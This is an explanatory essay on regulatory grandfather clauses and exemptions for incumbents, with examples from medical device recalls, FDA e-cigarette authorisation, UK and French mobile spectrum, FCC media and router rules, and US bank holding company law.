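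The 510(k) route's 71% share of serious recalls is smaller than its share of new devices, which was about 99%. Going by the GAO's figures for 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared about 12,100 devices through 510(k) and gave full approval to about 170 new ones.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* allowed for this by following devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017.

| Chance of a recall within nine years | Cleared through 510(k) | Full approval |
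|---|---|---|
| Any recall | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Most serious type (Class I) | 0.9% | 5.8% |

At any given time, a fully reviewed device was 2.74 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall. This doesn't show that full review makes devices dangerous, because the FDA reserves it mainly for products such as heart valves, where a small fault can kill, and manufacturers and doctors probably watch these more closely. A fair test would compare similar devices on both routes, but the law assigns devices to routes by risk.

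Comparing devices within the 510(k) route avoids part of this problem. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,194 devices that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023. Manufacturers had recalled 197 of them (6.2%), and 11 of those recalls were of the most serious type. Because surgeons had used some of the devices for fifteen years while others had hardly had time to fail, the study also modelled the time to each device's first recall.

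If a company bases a new device on a predicate with a hidden design fault, the new device may have the same fault. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* lists the use of recalled devices as predicates among the problems that research has documented. But a higher recall rate among devices with recalled predicates would not prove that they inherited a fault. Some types of device are riskier than others, and a new hip implant usually has older hip implants as predicates. Regulators may also examine a device more closely if a related device has already failed.

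Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a problem, so a device that works slightly worse than its rivals may never be recalled. A wording error on a label, however, can lead to a recall.

The largest gap in these safety records is that they leave out devices that never reached the market. Suppose inventors have 1,000 devices, of which 900 would help patients and 100 would harm them. A quick route admits all of them, and the manufacturers later recall the 100 harmful ones, a recall rate of 10%. Under a slow route, inventors can afford to apply for only 300 devices, of which 270 are useful and 30 are harmful. The agency approves all the useful devices and stops 25 of the harmful ones. The manufacturers later recall the other 5, so the recall rate is 5 in 275, or less than 2%.

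The slow route has a far better recall record, but recall databases omit the 630 useful devices and 95 harmful ones it kept out. If every useful device does the same amount of good, the quick route is better unless the harm from a harmful device is more than about 6.6 times the benefit of a useful one. Recall studies can help estimate that harm, but they contain almost nothing about the benefits.

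### Old cigarettes and new e-cigarettes

Cigarettes are the clearest example of an exemption for a product known to be dangerous. The tobacco law of 2009 exempted products that were on the American market as of 15 February 2007, more than two years before it passed. The FDA called these products "grandfathered" until August 2022, when it switched to "pre-existing". The agency's web pages differ on what "as of" means. *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* includes products sold on or before that date, while *Pre-Existing Tobacco Products* refers only to the date itself. The difference could matter for a brand that left the market in 2006.

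Any modification to a tobacco product ends its exemption, and the changed product then needs the FDA's permission like any other new one. Tobacco products also have a predicate route, and a 2021 FDA rule sets out what an applicant must submit to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one from 2007. A new cigarette can qualify if its differences from an old one raise no different questions of public health. The FDA can reject these claims, as it did for 28 cigarettes in April 2026, but an applicant does not have to show that the older cigarette was acceptable.

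Very few e-cigarettes were on sale in the United States in early 2007, so later ones generally had neither an exemption nor a suitable predicate. Their makers needed full authorisation, which requires evidence that selling the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". To judge this, the FDA weighs the benefit to smokers who switch against the harm to people who would otherwise not use nicotine, especially young people.

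To see how the test works, suppose a cigarette habit does 100 units of harm and an e-cigarette habit does 20. Each smoker who switches completely avoids 80 units, and each non-smoker who starts adds 20. The product then reduces total harm if fewer than four non-smokers start for each smoker who switches. The answer is much harder to find when the harm figures are less certain or smokers use both products.

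The FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016. A court eventually gave makers of products already on sale that August until 9 September 2020 to apply. GAO's *Tobacco Products*, an audit from September 2026, found that the FDA received just over 1,000 tobacco applications in 2018 and 2019 together, and more than 25 million in the next two years. FDA's *PMTA Acceptance Phase Metrics* shows what happened to the e-cigarette applications.

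| E-cigarette applications, October 2019 to September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Received | 26.6 million |
| Refused at the first check | 19.8 million |
| Refused at the second check | 5.2 million |
| Denied | 1.5 million |
| Authorised | 39 |

The success rate of about one in 680,000 is close to meaningless, partly because a single company applied for more than 17 million products. Each combination of ingredients, strength and size can count as a separate product, so a seller with 1,000 flavours in ten strengths and five bottle sizes has 50,000 of them. About 94% of the applications also failed one of the two early checks, before the main scientific review.

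The GAO found that the FDA took an average of 507 days to review a tobacco application, and that by the end of 2025 it had still not finished reviewing almost 132,000 applications from the surge of 2020 and 2021. Companies that applied in good faith had to wait behind many applications that had no chance of approval.

The FDA has since authorised more e-cigarettes, and in May 2026 it put the total at 45. Kanatt and Rumney of Reuters reported 48 in August, after the agency authorised three products in Juul's new JUUL2 range. FDA's *CTP Newsroom* lists no further e-cigarettes up to the end of October. All the authorisations went to five companies: R.J. Reynolds, Logic, NJOY, Juul and Glas. R.J. Reynolds belongs to a group that also sells cigarettes.

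### Did the rule protect the public?

Health groups see the low number of authorisations as evidence that most applicants could not show a benefit, and they believe the failure lies in enforcement. Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal* notes that nearly all the unauthorised products are flavoured disposables, the kind young people use most. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *FDA's Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress* (2026) objected immediately when the FDA authorised its first fruit flavours in May 2026.

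Supporters of harm reduction, who want smokers to have less dangerous ways to get nicotine, blame the approval system. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) says the FDA routinely misses a deadline set by Congress. R Street Institute's *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind* cites estimates that smoking and second-hand smoke kill more than 480,000 Americans a year. It also cites a 2026 Cochrane review that found strong evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit than patches or gum do. In the supporters' view, the law repeats the mistake of the Clean Air Act by exempting the most dangerous product and obstructing its replacement.

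The comparison with old power plants partly holds, because e-cigarettes are very probably less harmful than cigarettes even without the rules. But a new power plant usually replaces an old one, whereas teenagers who have never smoked may take up e-cigarettes, so the Cochrane finding covers only half of what the FDA has to consider.

The FDA has not settled on how to judge whether flavoured products benefit adult smokers. For years it required makers to show that their flavours helped adult smokers more than a tobacco flavour did. The JUUL2 menthol pod met that standard. According to the FDA, 28.4% to 49.3% of the smokers who used it had completely stopped smoking cigarettes at six weeks, compared with 19.9% to 34.6% for the tobacco flavour. But Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reports that Glas's mango and blueberry flavours showed no significant advantage. The FDA authorised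 them anyway, reasoning that young people were unlikely to use them because buyers must unlock each device.

In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FDA had adopted the flavour standard unlawfully, because the agency had skipped the public process for making a rule. The judges threw out the denials and sent the applications back to the FDA (LAW.co, *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA*, 2026). *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) puts the number of products at more than 1.2 million. The FDA had issued about 1.5 million e-cigarette denials by September 2025, so most of them may be open again.

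Neither side can easily test its view, because the rule did not keep the products off the market. The GAO cites an estimate of more than 6,000 e-cigarette products on sale in June 2024, most of them unauthorised. Since teenagers and smokers could still buy them, health groups cannot credit the denials with protecting teenagers, and their opponents cannot assume that smokers had nothing to switch to. The illegal market is also a poor guide to what a more lenient system would have allowed, since it favours sellers who are willing to break the law over those who would have paid for good studies.

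A company that obeyed the law had to stay out of the market or spend years on an application, while its competitors sold without permission. In September 2026 the FDA cited this illicit market when it announced that it would consider replacing its application rule. A faster route to authorisation would help law-abiding companies only if unauthorised products also became harder to sell.

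## Telecommunications: market records where incumbents kept their licences and approvals

A drug regulator can approve every product that meets its standard, but a telecoms regulator has a limited number of radio frequencies to license, because mobile networks that use the same frequencies in the same place interfere with each other. Most countries therefore have only a handful of network operators, and an entrant can't obtain an incumbent's frequencies by meeting a stricter standard. Most of the evidence on such cases comes from market shares, prices and regulators' forecasts.

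### Old licences for a new use

The British government awarded its first mobile licences, in the 900 MHz and 1800 MHz bands, in 1985 and 1991. It chose among applicants by comparing their plans instead of holding an auction. By 2007 Vodafone and O2 held the whole 900 MHz band, and T-Mobile and Orange held most of the 1800 MHz band. The fifth operator, Three, had no spectrum in either band. Its licence came from a 2000 auction of the 2100 MHz band, which the government had set aside for third-generation (3G) services such as mobile internet access.

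Low-frequency signals travel further and pass through walls more easily, so a network at 900 MHz needs fewer masts. This had helped Vodafone and O2 less than it might have, because European law restricted the band to second-generation (2G) calls, texts and slow data, and a 2G operator needs many masts in a city anyway to carry all the traffic. In a 3G network, a stronger signal also means faster connections for more people. So when European governments agreed to open the 900 MHz band to 3G, the old licences stood to become much more valuable. Vodafone and O2 were going to keep their frequencies for the new use, since no modification trigger prevented it.

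Ofcom, the British communications regulator, estimated in *Application of spectrum liberalisation and trading to the mobile sector* (2007) that an operator at 900 MHz would need about 12,500 fewer masts than one at 2100 MHz to provide the same quality of service, and would save about £1.25 billion over twenty years. It also estimated that if all five operators built 3G networks but only two could use the 900 MHz band, the country would forgo £3.75 billion in savings.

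Normally, a company that values an asset more can buy it from one that values it less. Ofcom doubted this would happen here, because part of the frequencies' value to an operator was keeping them from rivals. Suppose a block of spectrum would save Three 300 and is worth 100 to Vodafone, but a stronger Three would cost Vodafone 250 in lost profits. Vodafone wouldn't sell because it would need at least 350, and Three would pay at most 300.

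The band had room for about seven blocks, each a pair of 5 MHz channels, and an operator could get most of the savings from a single block. Ofcom therefore proposed that Vodafone and O2 give up a total of three blocks for auction. The operators responded in line with their interests. T-Mobile and Orange supported the plan, Vodafone and O2 said Ofcom had overestimated the benefits and underestimated the costs, and Three wanted a wider redistribution.

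### From three blocks to none

In a second *Application of spectrum liberalisation and trading to the mobile sector* (2009), Ofcom still found that 900 MHz had a large technical advantage. With 9,000 masts each, a 900 MHz network would deliver 8 megabits per second to 70% of indoor locations, and a 2100 MHz network to only 45%. But the switch to digital television was due to free similar frequencies around 800 MHz, so Ofcom expected the advantage to last only two to four years. It now proposed releasing one block in an auction closed to Vodafone and O2.

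Then T-Mobile and Orange merged to form Everything Everywhere, later called EE, which planned a network of about 18,000 sites and shared part of it with the operator Three. In *Advice to Government on the consumer and competition issues* (2010), Ofcom compared 13,000 sites at 2100 MHz with 7,000 at 900 MHz and found that the remaining advantage of 900 MHz was small and mostly deep inside buildings. Releasing a block of spectrum would cost £60 million to £210 million, probably more than the release was worth.

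| Ofcom's position | Expected advantage of 900 MHz | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | About £1.25 billion per operator | Release three blocks |
| February 2009 | Considerable, for two to four years | Release one block |
| October 2010 | Small, for two to four years | Release nothing, charge annual fees at market value |

Ofcom opened the band to 3G in January 2011 (MarkJ, 2011, *Ofcom Makes UK 2G 900MHz and 1800MHz Available for 3G Mobile Broadband*). The mobile operator Three objected. An Ofcom official told The Register (2011) that the advice had assumed other frequencies would soon be available to operators that lacked them. Three could therefore expect other frequencies, but would have to wait and pay for them.

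Mobile Europe's *Ofcom's in-building contradiction on 900MHz 3G* pointed to a tension in Ofcom's reasoning, which treated better indoor coverage as a benefit to consumers but not as a large advantage over competitors. The two claims are compatible because Vodafone's customers would get better coverage than before, while EE could offer nearly the same coverage from its larger number of masts. Three was in a weaker position because it depended on sharing a network with a competitor.

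The annual fees were meant to recover the incumbents' windfall. Three argued that Ofcom's method could set the fees well below market value and so entrench the distortion. Even a fee at full market value would have removed only the financial gain, leaving Vodafone and O2 with the frequencies and Three without them.

### What became of the entrants

Three competed in mobile data without low-frequency spectrum. In 2009 it had 6% of all British mobile subscribers, but 19% of 3G subscribers and about half of the data traffic. But nobody in Britain could yet use 900 MHz for 3G, so these figures can't show how Three would fare once Vodafone and O2 could use it.

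Ofcom later concluded that consumers would benefit from at least four strong national networks, and that only EE, Vodafone and O2 had enough spectrum for fourth-generation services. It therefore reserved some spectrum in its 2013 auction for a fourth operator (Ofcom, 2013), and Three won that spectrum. In *UK 4G spectrum consultation* (2011), Enders Analysis had described the proposed rules as largely designed to help Three.

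Three stayed in business but remained the smallest of the four networks, and in 2023 it agreed to merge with Vodafone. Both companies said they were too small to invest enough on their own. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) disagreed in part, finding in its *Summary of final report* (December 2024) that each company would probably build a better network alone than it had claimed it could. Some rankings had put Three's network last in 2020, but it had since improved and had the fastest 5G where it offered the service.

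The CMA's simulation predicted that the merger would raise prices by 5.5% at Three and 2.6% at Vodafone, and cost British consumers about £216 million a year. These figures give a rough idea of what competition from Three was worth, although they come from a model rather than observed prices. The CMA allowed the merger on condition that the companies invest in their network for eight years and protect certain prices for three years. In July 2026 Vodafone, an incumbent with 900 MHz spectrum, bought the remaining 49% of the merged business for £4.3 billion, completing its takeover of Three, which had entered the market without that spectrum.

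EE's record is evidence against blaming the old licences for this. Its two parent companies had held no 900 MHz spectrum either, yet the CMA found that EE consistently had the best network overall, while Vodafone ranked third in size. Having more masts and other frequencies evidently made up for much of the disadvantage. This supports Ofcom's 2010 judgement as it applies to EE, but is weaker evidence about a small entrant.

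France treated its entrant differently. In 2002 the regulator, ARCEP, added a condition to the three incumbents' licences that they might have to give up some frequencies to a fourth operator if they reused their old bands for 3G. This condition worked like a modification trigger. ARCEP's *Décision autorisant la société Free Mobile à utiliser des fréquences* (2010) gave the entrant, Free, one block at 900 MHz. The incumbents had eighteen months to clear it in most of the country and until the end of 2012 in the densest areas. They also had to let Free share some of their mast sites, and Free could negotiate to use one of their 2G networks where it had no coverage.

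Advanced Television's *Free secures French mobile licence* (2009) called France one of Europe's least competitive mobile markets and reported Free's promise to halve the average bill. ARCEP later repeated the approach at 1800 MHz. According to Total Telecom's *Spectrum rebalancing and balancing the books*, Free was to have 15 MHz in that band by May 2016 and each incumbent 20 MHz. In July 2026, Mobile News' *Telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel to become Vodafone's largest shareholder in £4.4bn deal* reported that Niel, Free's founder, had agreed to buy 16.2% of Vodafone.

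The incumbents had known about the French condition since 2002 and could plan for it, in line with Kaplow's argument about foresight. That was an advantage regardless of how well Free did. In Britain, Ofcom had to consider taking back frequencies from companies whose licences contained no such warning.

It is much harder to say whether the 900 MHz block made the difference for Free. Free also had help with sites and coverage, an existing broadband business, and incumbents that faced little competition. Three had a different owner, started years earlier and faced four rivals, while Free faced three. With only one entrant in each country, a researcher can't control for any of these differences the way the boiler study could with more than a thousand boilers.

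Comparing operators within a country doesn't isolate the effect of the old licences. Britain had five operators in 2009, and they differed in their frequencies, number of masts, date of entry and pricing. A single merger then changed most of these. Regulators also step in when an entrant looks weak, as Ofcom did in 2013, so an entrant's survival may mean either that the old licences did little harm or that the regulator repaired the harm.

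### Paying earlier users to leave

An entrant can sometimes pay an incumbent to move. In the mid-1990s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned frequencies for new mobile services in a band that fixed microwave links still partly occupied. The winners had the right to relocate those links if they compensated the users. Cramton, Kwerel and Williams (1998), in *Efficient Relocation of Spectrum Incumbents*, explain when such a right improves on ordinary bargaining.

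Suppose the frequencies are worth 100 to a mobile company, and moving a microwave link to another band costs 20. Both sides could gain from a deal at any price between 20 and 100. But if the link's owner can refuse and doesn't know how much the frequencies are worth to the company, it may hold out for 110 and get nothing. If the company can move the link by paying the cost of 20, the two sides have much less to negotiate.

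According to Cramton and colleagues, the right works well where only the entrant knows what the spectrum is worth to it, but outsiders can estimate the cost of moving. If regulators badly underestimate that cost, they may force out a user whose move costs more than the new service is worth. The dispute over 900 MHz came fairly close to these conditions. Ofcom could estimate a range for the cost of releasing a block, even if Vodafone and O2 contested its figures, but the block's value to rivals was very uncertain.

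The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, recommends a similar method for American government spectrum. The FCC would sell rights over an occupied band and give the existing users a deadline to leave. Even with money available, the transition can be slow. ITIF's *How to Align Incentives to Accelerate Spectrum Productivity* (2026) notes that the FCC must auction part of another band by July 2027, but refitting aircraft altimeters, which could suffer interference, might take until 2032. ITIF calls the idea of paying incumbents in advance to speed up the process helpful but risky.

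### Newspapers that kept their stations

In 1970 the FCC proposed to stop anyone from owning both a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same city, including those who already did. The final rule of 1975 banned new pairs and the transfer of existing ones but let most owners keep both, as Judge Bazelon explains in *National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting v. Federal Communications Commission*, the appeals court's ruling on the rule. The FCC ordered sales in only 16 "egregious cases", where one owner controlled a town's only daily newspaper and its only broadcast or television station.

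The appeals court wanted existing pairs broken up too. The Supreme Court reversed that part in *Federal Communications Commission v. National Citizens Committee for Broadcasting* (1978) and upheld the whole rule. It accepted the FCC's view that a newspaper and a station with the same owner were unlikely to offer truly diverse viewpoints, which justified the ban on new pairs. It also accepted the FCC's reasons for sparing existing pairs, which were that forced sales could disrupt service and reduce local ownership, and that owners with a good record could reasonably expect to have their licences renewed.

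The exemption allowed researchers to compare stations that belonged to a local newspaper with stations that did not. Pew Research Center (2003) analysed about 23,000 stories from 172 news programmes over five years and found that stations with a sister newspaper tended to produce better newscasts. But the sample included only six of the country's 26 such stations.

A 2007 study for the FCC by the economist Jeffrey Milyo compared stations' output before the 2006 elections. According to Gentzkow's summary in *Peer Review Evaluation*, its main findings were that stations with a sister newspaper broadcast one to two minutes (4% to 7%) more news than others, and 6% to 8% more local news. The other reviewers were harsher. In *Invited Peer Review of FCC Media Ownership Study 6*, Goldstein, Hale and Kaplan (2007) judged the data too limited to support the conclusions with reasonable confidence.

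Free Press and two consumer groups, which opposed relaxing the rule, then looked at whole markets instead of single stations. They found that where a newspaper owned a station, the other stations together broadcast about 25% less local news. For example, suppose four stations would each broadcast 100 minutes of local news. If a newspaper's ownership raises one to 107 and the other three fall to 75 each, the total drops by 17%, from 400 to 332. Looking only at the exempt station would miss this drop, and the comparison of coal boilers had the same problem.

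Free Press and its allies may be wrong about the causes, however. Newspapers often bought stations early, when the best channels were still available, and a dominant station, whoever owned it, could discourage rivals from investing in news. The FCC also granted a few waivers after 1975, as Pritchard (2002) notes in *Viewpoint Diversity in Cross-Owned Newspapers and Television Stations*, so the grandfather clause does not account for every jointly owned pair.

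*Media Consolidation*, a later study of the three largest American television groups, followed stations as they changed hands, which avoids some of these problems. It found large effects on coverage of local events and politics, but the direction differed between owners. If owners vary that much, an average over six stations, or even 26, may reflect particular companies more than joint ownership. I would therefore not rely on these studies to say whether the exemption improved local news. The FCC repealed the ban in 2017, and the Supreme Court let the repeal stand in 2021.

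### Approved routers and drones

Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of communications equipment that the government considers a threat to national security, and listed equipment can't get new authorisations. The earlier entries mostly covered companies from countries the United States regards as adversaries, including the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE.

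The FCC added foreign-made drones to its Covered List in December 2025 and foreign-made consumer routers on 23 March 2026, in both cases regardless of the country of origin. Baker McKenzie's *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Routers to Covered List* (2026) traces the router decision to a finding by government security officials three days earlier. A manufacturer can still apply to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval. A router counts as foreign if any major stage of its production, including design, happens abroad, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026).

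Router models that already had authorisation are exempt. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026), companies may keep importing and selling them, and households may keep using them. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes a narrower exemption, for routers produced before March 2026. That exemption would end when the existing stock runs out, whereas an exemption for approved models lets a foreign factory keep making them. Most of the law firms that describe the rule understand it as an exemption for models.

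On that reading, the immediate effect on supply should be small, because shops can restock the same routers. The effect should grow as models age and manufacturers can't replace them with new ones. Established foreign brands are also better off than foreign newcomers, because they have approved models to sell in the meantime. DJI, the largest drone maker, says the drone ban is meant to protect American manufacturers from competition. Less than nine months have passed since the router decision, so it is too soon to conclude much from market shares and prices.

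The security benefits also take time. The government found that foreign-made routers are a risk, but the rule leaves every installed router in place and lets people install more of the same models. It also omits business routers, some of which, as Davis Wright Tremaine observes, were targets in the attacks the government cited. Lerman Senter's *FCC Prohibits New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* compares the gentler treatment of routers with the programme to pay for removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in telephone networks.

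The modification trigger created a more immediate problem, because certain changes to an approved device require a new authorisation, which a foreign-made router can no longer get. Applied strictly, this could have stopped manufacturers from fixing security flaws in routers that millions of people already used. The FCC therefore issued a waiver for software updates, at first until 1 March 2027, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*. Modern Signal (2026), a consumer website, reports that the FCC later extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029. Hardware changes are still generally barred, so a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a chip may have to keep selling the old design or withdraw the model.

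The exemption may not be permanent. In late 2025 the FCC began considering whether to withdraw old authorisations, and it has proposed ending imports and sales of some approved equipment that it listed in 2024 or earlier. The proposal would not affect routers or the drones listed in December 2025, but Morgan Lewis thinks the agency may later treat routers similarly. Manufacturers and shops therefore have reason to sell approved models quickly, and less reason to invest in updating them.

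## Banking: legal histories of firms allowed to keep what newcomers could not have

American law generally keeps banks and other businesses under separate ownership. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 put companies that control banks under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and barred them from most other lines of business. A carmaker, for example, can't own an ordinary bank. The *Report Pursuant to Section 620 of the Dodd–Frank Act* (2016), a survey by the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) of what banks and their owners may do, explains the reasons. The government insures deposits and lends to banks in difficulty, and a commercial owner could in effect extend that protection to its other businesses. A carmaker's bank might also unfairly refuse to lend to a rival's dealer. Congress also worried that a few conglomerates would gain too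 much economic power.

Each time Congress tightened the separation, it spared some companies that had already combined a bank with another business. Some of these companies owned a thrift (also called a savings and loan), which traditionally takes deposits and makes home loans.

| Exemption | Cut-off date | Who qualified | Limits | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of a single bank (1970) | Other business carried on since 30 June 1968 | Some of the more than 1,000 companies that owned one bank | The Federal Reserve could end it to protect competition | Businesses that missed the date had to go by the end of 1980 |
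| Nonbank banks (1987) | 5 March 1987 | Companies that already owned one | 7% growth a year; no new kinds of business; ends on sale | Congress lifted the growth cap in the 1990s |
| Thrift owners (1999) | 4 May 1999 | Commercial companies that owned one thrift or had applied for one | Ends on sale | No end date |
| Commodities (1999) | In the business by 30 September 1997 | Two firms, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | 5% of total assets; no joint marketing with the bank | No end date, but both firms sold large parts of the business |
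| Industrial loan companies (1987) | None for owners | Any company that obtains a charter and deposit insurance | Only a few states offer the charter | Fell from 58 in 2006 to 34 in 2011; new approvals in 2026 |

### How one exemption led to the next

The 1956 Act covered only companies that controlled two or more banks. A company with a single bank could own any other kind of business, and so could a newcomer that bought one bank. In the late 1960s, several of the largest American banks set up one-bank holding companies to enter other businesses.

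The Act also contained true grandfather clauses. One let bank holding companies keep shares in other businesses that they had owned before 9 May 1956. Another protected companies affiliated with an investment company that had registered before 15 May 1955. According to PocketLaw's copy of the statute, Congress later withdrew this protection and gave these companies until the end of 1978 to give up either their banks or their other businesses.

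In 1970 Congress extended the Bank Holding Company Act to companies that owned a single bank. It let them keep businesses they had run continuously since June 1968 and gave them ten years to dispose of the rest. Most large banks had set up their holding companies after that cut-off date, which fell two and a half years before the law, so rushing to use the single-bank exemption gained them little lasting protection.

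Owners then found another way around the Act, the nonbank bank, which escaped regulation under it by giving up either commercial loans or demand deposits (those that customers can withdraw at any time). Nonbank banks began to attract attention around 1980, according to GAO, although the average customer might not have noticed any difference from an ordinary bank. Congress closed this gap in 1987 by extending the definition of a bank to all institutions with federal deposit insurance, with several listed exceptions. The exception for industrial loan companies is still the main way for a commercial company to own a bank.

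Congress therefore spent thirty years closing gaps it had left open. It had exempted types of institution, which let new owners in until it acted again, and by then there were more incumbents to exempt. Exempting only existing owners would have limited the exemption to a known group of companies.

### What a growth cap can and cannot do

The clause for nonbank banks had the tightest limits of all these clauses, but its 7% cap on yearly growth still let a bank nearly double in size in ten years. If prices rise by 4% a year, a bank growing at the cap still grows by almost 3% a year in real terms. If the rest of the banking industry grows by 5% a year, the bank also gains market share. The cap affects only a bank that would otherwise have grown faster. Over five years, a bank with assets of 100 would reach 249 if it grew by 20% a year, but only 140 under the cap.

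The number of exempt firms falls because a firm loses its exemption when it is sold, but the total assets of the exempt group can still grow. Suppose there are 100 exempt banks of equal size, and 5% of the remaining owners sell each year. After ten years, about 60 exempt banks are left. If each has grown by the permitted 7% a year, together they hold 18% more assets than the original 100 did.

Both limits have drawbacks. A cap on assets ignores risk, so it restrains a careful bank with many good borrowers but not a reckless bank that is growing slowly. Owners can also get around it by having the bank make loans and immediately sell them to the parent company. GAO's *Bank Holding Company Act* (2012), a congressionally mandated count of exempt institutions, found that many credit card banks did this and so had few assets of their own. Those banks had a different exemption, and the GAO does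 not suggest that they were avoiding a cap, but the same method would keep a capped bank under its limit. It would also tie the bank more closely to its owner, which the separation of banking from commerce is meant to prevent.

Owners are reluctant to sell a firm if its exemption ends on sale. An exempt bank might be worth 100 to its present owner. A better-run retailer could make it worth 120 with the exemption, but nobody could make it worth more than 90 without it. The owner therefore keeps the bank, the exemption survives, and the retailer never takes over. Owners of old power plants put off improvements for much the same reason.

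When Congress lifted the growth cap, it left the exemption in place. The cap had given exempt owners a reason to lobby against it, and the owners of the fastest-growing banks had the most to gain. The cap probably slowed a few successful banks, but it can't have reduced the number of exempt banks. Its effect would be difficult to measure separately, because the same banks were also barred from new activities and would lose their exempt status if sold.

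### Thrift owners and the two commodities firms

Until 1999 a company could own one thrift without restrictions on its other activities, and commercial companies such as General Electric, Macy's and Nordstrom bought thrifts. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of that year, which let banks combine with securities firms and insurers, stopped other commercial companies from doing the same. The existing owners kept their thrifts and their freedom to run other businesses, but could not pass that freedom on to a buyer.

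The same Act set a deadline for another group. A mainly financial company that became a bank's owner after the Act could keep its commercial holdings for up to ten years, and had to sell all of them by 12 November 2009. The Act set no deadline for the thrift owners, and in 2016 the Federal Reserve was still asking Congress to remove their exemption.

Congress added some supervision in 2010, after the financial crisis. If one of these owners also has commercial businesses, the Federal Reserve can require it to put its financial businesses into a separate holding company that must follow the normal rules. The owner remains partly exempt, since it keeps its shops or factories but loses some of its freedom in finance.

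The commodities clause is the narrowest of these exemptions. It applied to companies that entered the bank holding system after November 1999 and had already been in the commodities business by September 1997. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were investment banks outside that system in 1999, so they had no use for the clause until they became bank holding companies in September 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. It then allowed them to keep businesses such as storing oil and running power plants.

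JPMorgan, which had long been a bank holding company, could not use the clause. Like several other banks, it had to ask the Federal Reserve for permission to trade physical commodities. Banks with this permission could not own storage, transport or mining facilities, and the commodities they held could be worth no more than 5% of their tier 1 capital, roughly the shareholders' own money in the firm. The limit for the two exempt firms was 5% of total assets. For a firm with assets of 1,000 and tier 1 capital of 80, the ordinary limit would be 4 and the exempt limit 50.

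### The Senate inquiry and the call for repeal

In November 2014 a Senate subcommittee reported on the commodities activities of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan. Its two-year investigation drew on 90,000 pages of documents and 78 interviews and briefings, according to Fortune's *Senate probe says Goldman, other banks exploited commodity markets* (2014). The subcommittee said the banks had built up huge stocks of aluminium, oil, jet fuel and other goods, gained unfair trading advantages, and not properly protected themselves against large losses. Fortune judged that the report offered no damning new details.

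The inquiry is weak evidence about the effects of the grandfather clause itself, because the senators accused JPMorgan, which did not have the exemption, of much the same things as the two firms that did. If a bank under the stricter rules also built up large stocks, the fault may lie in letting banks handle commodities at all. To isolate the clause's effect, one would have to examine what the exempt firms did with facilities that JPMorgan could not own.

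The Federal Reserve focused on those facilities when it recommended repeal in 2016. An oil spill can cost far more than the tanker and its cargo are worth, and some environmental laws make a facility's owner pay even if the owner was not careless. A large enough loss could also frighten the bank's lenders. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC report says that owning pipelines or warehouses may also give a firm early information about supply, an advantage most of its rivals could not obtain. The Federal Reserve proposed a transition period to let the two firms wind down their business without disruption.

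The banks disputed the criticism. At the Senate hearing, Goldman executives denied that the firm's warehouse company had manipulated the aluminium market. Banks had also long argued that handling actual oil and metal helps them serve the producers and manufacturers who are their clients. After the 2016 report, Long and Springer (2016), two lawyers at Gibson Dunn, called the Federal Reserve's proposals "shocking" in *The Federal Reserve’s De-Risking of Merchant Banking and Commodities Activities*, because they would undo parts of a law Congress passed in 1999. One of the proposals would have stopped banks' owners from buying whole nonfinancial companies as investments.

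Congress did not act on the recommendation, but by then Goldman had sold its metal warehouses and Morgan Stanley had sold most of its physical oil business. Public criticism, stricter capital rules and poor profits had all made commodities less attractive, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. An exemption can remain in law after the firms that hold it have lost much of their interest in it, so counting the exemptions still in force would overstate their effect.

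### Industrial loan companies, an exemption that stayed open

Industrial loan companies began in the early 1900s as small state-chartered lenders to factory workers who could not borrow from ordinary banks. Most are in Utah, and most now do nearly everything a bank does but generally don't offer checking accounts. The 1987 exemption applies no matter who owns the industrial loan company, so a commercial firm can still set one up if a state grants a charter and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, approves.

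The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Holding Companies* (2024) calls the Federal Reserve the "umbrella" supervisor of an ordinary bank's whole corporate group. The FDIC supervises an industrial loan company and its dealings with its owner, but nobody supervises the entire group. The Federal Reserve objects to this gap more than to how these banks are run. It points to an industrial loan company that failed in 1999, partly because its parent had borrowed heavily, and notes that several companies that failed or needed help in 2008 owned such banks. The 2008 cases are weak evidence, since many ordinary bank holding companies also needed help that year.

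Exempt banks' assets fell from $212.7 billion in 2006 to $102.4 billion in 2011, partly because several of the largest owners gave up their exemption. American Express, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the car lender GMAC all became bank holding companies during the financial crisis, presumably because they now valued closer ties to the Federal Reserve more than freedom from its rules.

The other reason was that the FDIC stopped approving new industrial banks in 2006, after Walmart's 2005 application met fierce opposition, much of it from small banks. In 2010 Congress imposed a three-year freeze on new banks with commercial owners. By the time the freeze ended in July 2013, an exemption that was formally open to new firms had come to work like a grandfather clause. Toyota and BMW had charters from before the financial crisis, as Banking Dive notes, and could fund car loans with insured deposits,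 while Ford and General Motors could not.

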